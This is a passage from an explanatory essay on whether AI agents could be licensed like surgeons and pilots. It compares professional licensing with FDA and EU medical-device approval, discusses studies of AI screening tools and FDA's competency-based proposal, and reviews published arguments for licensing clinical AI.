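# Licensing AI Agents Like Professionals: Examinations, Supervised Practice, Recurrent Checks and Revocation

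## What a professional license is and how surgeons and pilots get one

A professional license is legal permission to do work that is illegal without it, and the authority that grants the license can revoke it. In the United States, states license most professions, including medicine and law, while the federal government licenses pilots. Almost one in four American jobs now requires a license (Hadley, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, 2022).

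AI systems have started to take over some licensed work, and some researchers and lawmakers want to license those systems roughly as a state licenses a doctor. Surgeons and pilots pass examinations, work under supervision, keep within set limits, go through repeated checks, and can lose their licenses. These requirements developed around people, but software makers can copy their products without limit and change them overnight. How much of this system would work for software depends on what each part does when applied to people.

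### One surgeon, four kinds of approval

License, certification, credentialing and privileging sound like near-synonyms. An American general surgeon needs to deal with all four, and they come from different bodies.

A surgeon first earns a medical degree at a four-year medical school. To practice, she also needs a license from the medical board of the state where she will work. *About Physician Licensure*, published by the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), lists what the boards require: the degree, a pass in a national licensing examination, at least one year of hospital training after medical school (two or three in some states), and disclosures about health, malpractice and criminal convictions. Most candidates take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which began in 1992 and gives the boards what the USMLE program describes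 as a common evaluation system. Students usually take the first two parts in medical school and the last during residency, the years of hospital training that follow. Most boards also issue residents a permit that lets them practice only under supervision within the training program.

According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), a surgeon's state license covers the "general, undifferentiated practice of medicine", and no state licenses doctors by specialty. The state license would therefore also allow a psychiatrist to remove an appendix.

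A certification is an organization's statement that a person has met a standard, and the law may or may not require it. The American Board of Surgery, a private nonprofit, certifies surgeons, and its *Booklet of Information* (2025) sets out the requirements. The candidate completes five years of surgical residency with increasing responsibility. She logs at least 850 operations as surgeon, including 200 as chief resident, the most senior trainee on the case. Her program director vouches for her judgment, technical skill and ethics. She then takes an eight-hour examination of about 300 multiple-choice questions. Once she has passed it and holds a full state license, she takes an oral examination. It has three half-hour sessions, each with two examiners who ask how she would diagnose and treat common surgical problems. Neither examination requires her to operate, so the evidence of her operating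 skill comes mostly from the case log and her supervisors.

Board certification is voluntary. The American Board of Surgery says its aim is to judge education, training and knowledge, "not to designate who shall or shall not perform surgical operations". Price writes in *Clarifying the Difference Between Medical Licensure and Board Certification* that a license marks the minimum for practicing medicine, while certification marks proficiency in a specialty. Most American doctors get certified anyway, partly because hospitals look for it.

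Before a surgeon can operate in a hospital, the hospital must also credential her, which means checking and recording the evidence that she is qualified. ECRI's *Medical Staff Credentialing and Privileging* describes how physicians submit their credentials for review, with a recommendation going to the hospital's governing board. The hospital then decides which procedures she may perform there, which is called privileging. It might approve her for hernia repairs and gallbladder removals but not for liver transplants. NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020) reproduces the privileging rules for hospitals that take part in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. These hospitals must consider a surgeon's character, competence, training, experience and judgment, and may not decide on board certification alone. They must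 assess her ability to perform each task individually, and may not grant a privilege for something the hospital does not do, however skilled she is at it.

The state makes the broadest decision about a surgeon, and the hospital makes the most specific one. Anyone who proposes to license an AI agent "like a doctor" has to specify which of these decisions they want to copy, because the state's decision is the one called a license but gives the least information about what its holder can do.

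### The airline pilot

One federal agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), licenses pilots. It calls the licenses "certificates", but they are licenses in the sense used above because the law forbids the work without them.

To captain an airliner, a pilot needs an airline transport pilot certificate. *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements*, in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), requires applicants to be of good moral character and normally at least 23. They must finish an approved training course before the written knowledge test on multiengine airplanes, and meet the flight-experience requirement before the practical test, in which an examiner assesses their flying. The standard experience requirement is 1,500 hours as a pilot. The captain also needs a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft that requires its own practical test, and, under the eCFR's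 *§ 61.23 Medical certificates*, a first-class medical certificate. Before taking command at an airline, the pilot must have flown 1,000 hours in air carrier operations, mostly as a co-pilot. LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, a reprint of the federal rule, also bars an airline from using a captain who has not recently passed a proficiency check in the aircraft type.

Pilots also have something like a residency. Military pilots and graduates of certain aviation degree programs can get a restricted certificate with fewer than 1,500 flight hours. It lets them serve as co-pilots until they reach that total, according to the FAA's *Pilot Training* page.

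Many of these requirements followed a crash in February 2009. A Colgan Air crew approaching Buffalo failed to notice that the airplane was slowing, then reacted wrongly to the stall warning. Everyone aboard died, as did one person on the ground. Congress responded by requiring airline co-pilots, as well as captains, to hold the airline transport certificate, which requires logged flight hours. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) implemented this requirement and added the training course and the type rating for co-pilots. The agency estimated that Congress's certificate requirement would cost about $6.4 billion in total, and could not identify any resulting reduction in accidents. It expected the added course and type rating to cost about $313 million and bring $577 million in safety benefits. This does not show that the certificate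 requirement has no safety benefit, but the agency plainly had a better case for training aimed at known weaknesses than for requiring more flight hours.

An examiner assesses a pilot by watching them fly, in an aircraft or a simulator, while a surgeon's board examiners hear her talk about her work. A pilot's license also limits which types of aircraft the pilot may fly. In medicine, each hospital sets the limits on what a surgeon may do.

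### The five parts and what they are for

Licensing in both professions combines an entry examination, supervised practice, limits on scope, recurrent checks and revocation. An AI agent might fit only some of these, so it helps to know the purpose of each.

The entry examination keeps people who lack basic knowledge or skill away from patients and passengers. It is fairly cheap and gives every candidate a comparable test, wherever they trained.

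Supervised practice is real work done under a qualified person who can review it or step in to correct mistakes. It trains people and also produces evidence about how they work. An examination provides less of this evidence because it lasts only hours and candidates know they are being tested. Over years of residency, supervisors also see how trainees work on tired nights and with unusual patients that an examiner wouldn't think to include.

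A professional license covers only certain tasks and conditions, called its scope of practice. It limits holders to work they have shown they can do. A pilot who has shown competence in one type of airliner, for example, has not shown it in another.

Recurrent checks are repeated tests of competence that the holder must pass to keep the license. They exist because skills fade, health declines and the field changes. Hospitals similarly reappraise each surgeon periodically to decide whether to renew her privileges.

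Revocation removes practitioners whom the earlier parts of licensing should have stopped or who have since become dangerous. It is also meant to deter others from carelessness. The American Board of Surgery can withdraw a certificate for reasons that include a falsified application, the loss of a state license or hospital privileges, and care below an acceptable level. NAMSS reproduces a requirement that hospitals report limits on a practitioner's privileges to the appropriate authorities, such as the National Practitioner Data Bank.

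### What the regime takes for granted

All of this rests on assumptions that medicine and aviation rarely need to spell out, because for people they are mostly true.

A professional license belongs to one person. The surgeon who passed the examination is the same person who performs the operations, and she operates on one patient at a time. If she operates badly, her working hours limit how many patients she can hurt before a colleague notices. The hospital can keep everything about her in one file.

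Licensing also assumes that the holder has one career, because revocation deters only someone who would mind losing the license. A newly certified surgeon has spent at least nine years in medical school and residency. If her license were revoked, she would lose the living she trained for, and the revocation would be on her record when she applied in another state.

Professional licensing also relies on competence changing slowly. The American Board of Surgery reviews the case of a resident who returns after four or more years away from training. It also requires a surgeon who has not pursued certification in the ten years since residency to return for the final two years of training. These rules make sense if competence declines over years. Airlines check pilots more often, but those checks also rely on a pilot's competence changing little in the few months after passing.

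Licensing also assumes that skill carries over from tested cases to untested ones. Some 300 questions and ninety minutes of conversation stand in for every patient the surgeon will ever meet. That is reasonable if someone who thinks clearly about one bleeding patient will usually think clearly about the next. Even with people, regulators trust this assumption only up to a point. Type ratings exist because regulators don't trust a pilot's skill to carry over from one aircraft to another, and the American Board of Surgery warns that its certificate does not imply competence in the full range of complex operations. These limits make the assumption a natural place to look for trouble with AI.

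### Models, agents and configurations

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that programmers write. A language model, for example, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that carries out tasks with little or no human approval of each step.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure medicine. The agent reads the patient's record, asks about side effects, and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The configuration is the agent as deployed, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools, data access and settings. Here the model handles the language and much of the judgment, the written instructions cover when to refuse, the tools include a connection to the pharmacy's ordering system, and the agent has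 access to patient records. The organization that builds the model or the agent is the developer, and the clinic, which puts the agent to work for patients, is the deployer.

Two clinics can run the same model in different configurations. For example, one configuration may send every patient over eighty to a doctor, while the other does not. The configuration changes if the clinic rewrites the instructions or the developer switches to a newer model, but the patient may still see the same name on the screen.

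### Four things called "AI licensing"

Leaving copyright aside, people use the phrase "AI licensing" for at least four policies. The prescription agent shows how they come apart.

A state could license the engineers who build an AI agent. Sharma (2023) made the case for this in *Setting a Higher Bar*, proposing accredited degrees, a mandatory license to build AI, codes of conduct written by the profession, and malpractice suits against engineers who fall short. Sharma's main argument is that regulation should reach the people who make the early design choices, because safeguards added at the end of development are easy to get around, and that an engineer with a license to lose has grounds to refuse an order to skip safety checks. One objection is that AI development has no settled standards to enforce. Sharma replies that medicine and law also began with crude minimum standards and refined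 them, and that AI already has some, such as deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before release. Another objection is that boards and executives decide what a company builds. Sharma compares them to hospital managers, who set budgets but cannot force a physician to commit malpractice.

The record of licensing software engineers is discouraging, though. Hadley recounts that Texas began licensing them in 1998, although the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed the step as premature. A national engineering exam for software followed in 2013, but the examiners dropped it in 2019 after 81 candidates had taken it. Hadley also notes that a doctor has to put the patient's interests first, while many AI developers work for companies whose duty is to shareholders. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of Sharma's plan but doubted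 that it was feasible. Even if it were, an engineer's license is evidence about the engineer, so it would make a carefully built prescription agent more likely but wouldn't show that any given agent works.

A government could also license developers, so that only companies with permission may build certain models. Or it could test each model before release and decide whether the developer may put it on the market. Sharma opposes licensing either companies or products, arguing that it would entrench the large firms that already dominate, whereas a licensed engineer could leave and start a rival. Both policies apply before a model is put to a particular use. A general-purpose model may end up renewing prescriptions, drafting contracts and booking flights, and permission to build or release it is little evidence of how well it does any one of these jobs.

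Licensing the agent to do a job means permitting a particular configuration to do particular work under stated conditions. For example, an agent might be licensed to renew blood-pressure prescriptions for adults at one clinic, provided it refers certain cases to a doctor. Of the four policies, the comparison with surgeons and pilots concerns only this one. Even if the engineers, the developer and the model were all licensed, the agent could still renew prescriptions badly because the clinic had written poor instructions or connected it to incomplete records. Similarly, American medical schools are accredited, but state medical boards still require their graduates to earn their own licenses.

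## How product-safety law approves AI systems

Governments already approve software for dangerous work, mostly under the laws that cover pacemakers and aircraft parts. Product approval is permission to sell or use a product, based on evidence about its design and performance for a stated purpose. It can cover a program with no hardware attached, which medical regulators call software as a medical device. The case for licensing AI agents like surgeons therefore depends on what product approval doesn't cover.

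### From intended use to fault reports

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A maker first states the device's intended use, including what it does, for which patients, and who will use it. For example, a company might make software for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. It might state that the software detects more than mild retinopathy in photographs of the eyes of adults with diabetes, at a primary care clinic, without a specialist looking at the pictures. If the company later wants to sell the software for glaucoma, it needs new evidence.

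A device's intended use largely determines whether it is Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high), and the class largely determines how the FDA reviews it. For most Class II devices, the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA "clears" it. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo review. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

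The amount of evidence required depends on the task. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) describes the requirements for software that screens for retinopathy on its own. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) must both exceed 80%, even at the low end of the margin of error. The maker must measure both in a study of new patients in primary care, against a reference standard that predicts how the disease will progress.

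The FDA regulates the company as well as its product. Hunt and colleagues list the rules and standards a maker of such software normally follows, which cover its quality system, software development, risk management, usability and security. The FDA has also tried approving firms instead of individual products. An inspector can ask how the company tested a change or handled a complaint, whereas a state medical board can learn how a surgeon developed only from her school, her training and her examination results.

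If the FDA finds the evidence sufficient, it permits the maker to market the device for the stated use. The maker must then report to the agency deaths, serious injuries, certain malfunctions, and many of its corrections and recalls. Each device carries an identifier, which helps investigators trace a fault to a particular version. Other rules cover changes to approved products, and injured patients can sue under product liability law.

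The process is slow and expensive. Hunt and colleagues say the necessary studies often cost tens of millions of dollars. The FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, but they say even the most widely used ones reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. They attribute this low reach partly to regulatory complexity and uncertainty.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

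In Europe, devices go through a process called conformity assessment rather than review by a single agency like the FDA. The maker assembles evidence that its product meets the legal requirements, and for riskier products an independent organization called a notified body checks it. The maker then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

Medical software goes through product-safety approval under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa by default (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). It rises to Class IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration, and to Class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm.

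The EU AI Act, published in 2024, adds a second set of requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or because the Act lists its use, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency calls come first. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, keep logs, make sure people can override it, and keep monitoring it after sale. A device maker can show compliance with both laws in one procedure.

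Many of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed most of the high-risk rules. The dates below come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

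| Part of the AI Act | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, such as the ban on social scoring | Applies since February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Most other rules, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on apps that make sexual images of people without consent | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
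| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the last row. A European hospital can therefore buy diagnostic software that has passed conformity assessment as a medical device, even though the Act's requirements on training data and human oversight will not apply for more than a year and a half.

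The delay occurred partly because the technical standards did not exist. According to the European Parliament's timeline, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A maker that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Without a standard, each maker has to show for itself that it complies. A licensing board for AI agents would face the same shortage, because it too would need an agreed definition of good performance.

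### A narrow task with a clear answer

Breast cancer screening shows how good the evidence for a medical product can get. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal there. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

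The researchers then waited two years to see which women developed interval cancers, meaning cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings. This is a more demanding measure than the detection rate, which a screening program can raise by finding small tumors that would never have done harm. Interval cancers include the dangerous ones the program missed.

Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. The trial did achieve its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. Interim results had already shown that AI support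 cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The Swedish researchers tested the software on the job it would go on to do, on the same kind of women, and compared it with the practice it would replace, so they hardly had to infer anything. No surgeon is licensed on evidence this direct, because examiners have to extrapolate from a sample. The researchers could test the software this way because it takes one kind of input and answers one question, and the answer can later be checked. The result covers only software working with radiologists and is not evidence that the software could read mammograms alone.

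### General-purpose models on the same kind of task

Diabetic eye screening is a similarly narrow task, and regulators have already cleared devices for it. Hunt and colleagues tested how well four general-purpose models from 2024 could do it without special training. They gave the models a public set of retinal photographs and used three styles of instruction: a bare request, a request with medical background, and one with worked examples.

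The main measure of the models' performance was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.83, a smaller OpenAI model reached 0.66, and xAI's Grok reached 0.66 at best. Retina specialists score about 0.94 on the same photographs. Google's Gemini gave no usable answer in 15% of cases when given the bare request.

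Given only the bare request, GPT-4o identified just 54% of diseased patients and correctly cleared 91% of healthy ones. When the researchers lowered the threshold for a positive result, the best setting identified 88% of diseased patients but cleared only 63% of healthy ones, far below the FDA's standard.

Even these scores probably overstate how well the models performed. The photographs and their correct labels were public, so the training data may have included them. The study also used an easier reference standard than the FDA requires, which the researchers estimate inflates performance by 10% to 30%. But the models are now two years old, so the scores are poor evidence about current ones. Abràmoff also founded the company behind the first cleared device for this task, so an independent replication would be useful. The team published its code, which should make that easy.

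The comparison with human doctors will probably remain relevant longer than the scores. Hunt and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists caught only 30% to 40% of cases when researchers judged them by the strictest reference standard. Those doctors would fail the FDA's test for a device, but they never have to take it because hardly anyone checks a licensed doctor's accuracy on particular tasks.

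Hunt and colleagues suggest a route between the two regimes. A developer would fix a general model's instructions, inputs and thresholds for one task and validate the model on that task. A state medical board could then license this configuration to assist physicians, roughly as it licenses physician assistants. The researchers acknowledge that a board might require only that the software match an average clinician, whereas cleared devices have had to do better. For a task as narrow as eye screening, a license could easily mean a lower standard than device clearance.

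### One model, many uses and several makers

Medical device law first requires an intended use, which a general agent may not have. Khan and Saeed give the example of one language model in two configurations. In the first, it drafts clinical notes and referral letters for a doctor to check. This configuration has no medical purpose of its own, so it mainly has to meet privacy and transparency rules. In the second, the model questions patients about their symptoms and advises them how urgently they need care. This configuration probably counts as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system, and needs assessment by a notified body.

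This works well as long as the two configurations stay separate. But a clinic may want one agent that writes the letters, renews the prescriptions and answers patients' messages. A patient who writes about a missing letter may also mention chest pain, which moves the agent from paperwork to triage without anyone changing its software. Listing all its uses wouldn't help much either, because each may need its own evidence, and the Swedish trial took 106,000 women and two years of follow-up to settle one question about one task.

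The maker can also be hard to identify. One company trains the model, a second builds the agent, and the clinic writes the instructions and connects the records. Under the AI Act, an organization that gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, possibly the clinic, takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. The model's developer must give the clinic the documents it needs, but Khan and Saeed warn that a clinic may have no practical way to force it to, especially if the developer is outside the EU. The developer may also retrain the model, so that the agent treats patients differently even though nobody at the clinic changed it.

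American regulators have the same difficulty. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would have the device's manufacturer evaluate the finished product, including any model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for manufacturers to cite. Hospitals and doctors want more of the responsibility to fall on the tools' makers. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups have told the FDA that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That argument is persuasive for a finished product, but less so when the hospital has written many of the instructions itself.

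### Software that only advises a clinician

Much medical software never reaches the FDA. In 2016 Congress excluded some programs that advise clinicians from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, a program must meet four conditions. The first, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that it must not analyze medical images or signals, which rules out mammography and retinal software. Second, it must work with medical information such as records and guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the other two: the program must support or make recommendations to a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for them independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

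In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these conditions. It now chooses not to enforce the device rules (a practice called enforcement discretion) against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The change answered critics of the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that one of them, the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought that version went beyond the statute.

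A small change in what software predicts can determine whether it is regulated as a device. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* gives the example of software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and laboratory results, which can stay outside device law. If it predicts an imminent event instead, it becomes a regulated device. Software for patients gets no such exemption, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page confirms that the agency's existing policies still cover device software meant for patients or caregivers.

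Congress was relying on the doctor as the safeguard. Khan and Saeed, who write about the same boundary in European law, doubt that this is enough. They cite research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion, which shows that clinicians often rely on software even when the decision is formally theirs. They would classify software by its foreseeable influence on the care of individual patients, whatever its maker calls it. This would make the law less certain for makers, who know what they have declared but can only guess how doctors will behave. Still, a doctor who has a minute to approve each of two hundred recommendations is not usefully reviewing them. Under the American exemption, an agent could do most of the reasoning in such a clinic even if no regulator had tested it.

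### Aircraft and pilots

Aviation uses both product approval and professional licensing. The FAA approves an aircraft's design with a type certificate, the factory with a production certificate, and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. It examines pilots separately, and the type rating links the two systems by qualifying a pilot to fly a particular type of aircraft.

So far, aviation regulators have approved automation as part of the aircraft. In 2020 the FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands if the pilot becomes incapacitated. Autoland does the pilot's whole job for the rest of that flight, but the FAA approved it as equipment rather than licensing it as a pilot. The precedent is limited because Autoland is for emergencies and the flight has to begin with a licensed pilot.

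The FAA set out its approach to newer AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The roadmap advises against describing an AI system as though it were a person. The FAA regards AI systems as tools that people design and operate, and it worried that human terms would obscure which of those people are accountable. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it goes into service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Learned AI fits existing approval methods far better.

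In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The proposal does not cover an AI system that flies an airliner in place of its crew, the case where a comparison with pilots would matter most.

The FAA's warning is a fair objection to calling an AI agent a licensee if the word lets the companies behind it avoid responsibility. It is a weaker objection to testing an agent the way examiners test a pilot, because a regulator could require a similar test and still hold the manufacturer responsible.

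### Testing a product like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the agency is considering, as its central idea, a "competency-based approach" similar to the way doctors are evaluated. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the agency modeled this approach on medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting. A device would first take standardized tests outside the clinic. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example on past patients' records or in a study with new patients, and might have to keep testing after sale.

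The FDA's approach is the best reply to the complaint that a general agent has no single use. Examiners don't test a doctor on every case she may meet, and the FDA reasons that nobody can do so for a device with open-ended inputs either. This account of the agency's reasoning comes from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics helps companies get devices cleared, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it describes the FDA's paper in detail. The FDA would test the finished product in the configuration its maker intends to deploy, not the bare model.

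The amount of testing would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice on a cream for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency room would rank high, although both are only information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not lower its rank.

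With these changes, device law could use the parts of professional licensing that produce evidence and keep its own controls on the maker. One national body would review systems, the company would have to report faults, and no one would need to decide whether software can hold a license. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk scale, with refinements.

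There is little precedent yet. Innolitics says that the FDA cleared a product from a company called UpDoc in December 2025, and that the product uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol underneath, with clinicians supervising. MedTech Dive, writing after the August paper came out, said that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Either way, no one has yet shown that device law can handle a general medical agent.

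Lenz finds a basic gap in the FDA's paper, which does not explain how to write design requirements for software whose answers vary. Makers normally use those requirements to decide what counts as passing. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward, a trade that Lenz says it has suggested before but been reluctant to make. Covington found no separate framework in the paper for agents that plan and carry out several steps, only questions about whether they need extra oversight.

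RAPS's overview *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which offered conflicting advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page expressly leaves open whether existing law allows the approaches it discusses, and Lenz thinks that monitoring devices after sale may require new authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA decides which devices a company may sell and the states decide who may practice medicine, so an agent that diagnoses and prescribes on its own arguably falls under both.

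## The argument for licensing AI agents as practitioners

An agent that diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor is doing what states license doctors to do. Some researchers and policy groups conclude that a licensing authority should examine and license the agent too. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. AI agents now do work that the law reserves for licensed people.
2. Product approval covers a stated use, so it cannot cover open-ended work.
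3. Licensing can judge broad competence from a sample of it.
4. Regulators can apply the parts of a professional license to software.

If all four hold, governments have a reason to license agents that do professional work, and a method for doing it. Even supporters doubt parts of the argument, though, and they disagree about what the license should cover.

### Who proposes what

The idea dates from 1996, when Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer, proposed a "Turing Registry" for software agents in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*. He worried that when many agents interact across a network, nobody can trace a loss to one party's fault. Under his plan, a developer would submit an agent for certification, and the registry would quote an insurance premium that rose with the agent's risk. If a certified agent was later involved in a loss, the registry would pay without proof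 of fault. Karnow thought the plan could be self-enforcing if people refused to deal with uncertified agents. The plan offered voluntary certification with insurance rather than a license, and its main purpose was to compensate victims.

The recent medical proposals start from the training of doctors instead. In *The Lancet* in 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed certifying generalist medical AI (systems that can handle many kinds of clinical task) through a pathway modeled on how doctors qualify.

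*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) proposes licensing AI in a similar way to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose licenses let them see patients with varying amounts of supervision. Trang (2025) reports in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the developer would get a license for the base model, and the licensing authority would then specify the model's scope of practice.

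Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed this approach in *JAMA* in April 2026 for agents that treat patients without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, the health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman described a hypothetical rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI model passes standardized examinations, then works in the clinic while human clinicians review its cases. If it does well enough, it gets a license for defined work in that clinic. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It hands over any case that looks serious or falls outside its scope.

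Bressman's group would license the base model, and that license would apply in every clinic that used it, whereas Bergman wants to license a model in a particular setting. Asked about a federal plan to review powerful models before release, Bergman said that such reviews happen at the wrong level, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." The proposals overlap, since Bressman's group would also have each health system vet the model before using it. But Bergman's is closer to licensing the configuration that patients actually encounter.

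### Software that does a doctor's work

The best support for the first premise comes from Utah, which lets the company Doctronic use software to renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls this a threshold no one had crossed before, because the authority to prescribe had always required years of education, supervised training, standardized tests and a license. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe with state approval. It had not left committee when Bressman wrote in April, and he takes its existence as a sign that the law is unsettled.

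However, an agent can do a professional's work without practicing the profession. If a doctor writes a protocol for renewing blood-pressure medicine and software carries it out, the doctor is arguably the one practicing, and the software is her instrument. Aviation regulators took a similar view when they approved Autoland as equipment. McGuireWoods, a law firm, advises healthcare providers to define when a physician must take over from AI that is acting autonomously, such as by following the physician's protocol. This objection to licensing is persuasive for routine renewals, but it weakens as the agent decides more, because a doctor who neither saw the case nor wrote the rule that settled it is hardly practicing medicine on that patient.

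Even if the first premise is true, it shows only that agents and the law conflict, and a state could end the conflict by shutting the agents down. Supporters need a reason to let them work, and Bergman's reason is the shortage of doctors. AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but the number of clinicians limits the gain, and seeing more patients can worsen burnout. He doubts that this approach can make up for a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. He thinks only agents that handle some care with little or no supervision can expand capacity enough. The opening of the *JAMA* article, which IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) reproduces, also links the shortage to the need for a new way to regulate.

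The shortage is a good reason to want autonomous agents if they are competent, but a weak reason to license them rather than approve them as devices. Device approval can also permit autonomy, as it already does for some retinopathy screening.

### Open-ended work

Device law requires a product to have an intended use, and general agents fit that requirement poorly. Bressman notes that a single generative model can interpret laboratory results, work out doses and counsel patients about managing a disease, and he thinks this sounds more like a practitioner than a device. The best objection is that device law can adapt, as the FDA's competency-based approach is meant to show.

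Licensing also avoids the problem less fully than its supporters suggest. Bressman and colleagues propose a license that would list the approved functions, such as interpreting images, along with the patients the system may serve and how independently it may act. This is close to a list of intended uses. If the authority requires separate evidence for each function, an agent with forty functions needs forty sets of evidence, and licensing will be about as slow as device approval. A license saves work only if good performance on some functions counts as evidence about the others, so the second premise favors licensing only if the third is true.

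### Judging competence from a sample

Medical licensing has dealt with broad and uneven competence before. Bressman recounts that it emerged in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of medical schools in North America, exposed wide differences in the quality of teaching and led to standardized training. State boards still grant licenses, but under fairly similar requirements that national bodies oversee. Bressman sees the same need for common standards in AI, where he fears each company will define its own benchmarks and persuade regulators to accept them.

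This history supports common standards more than it supports judging competence from a sample of questions. The reforms after 1910 changed how doctors trained, and examination scores became more informative because every candidate had also completed a similar course of study. Language models have no such shared course. Two models may reach the same score in very different ways, so an examiner has less reason to assume that a model's performance on the questions asked would carry over to those left out.

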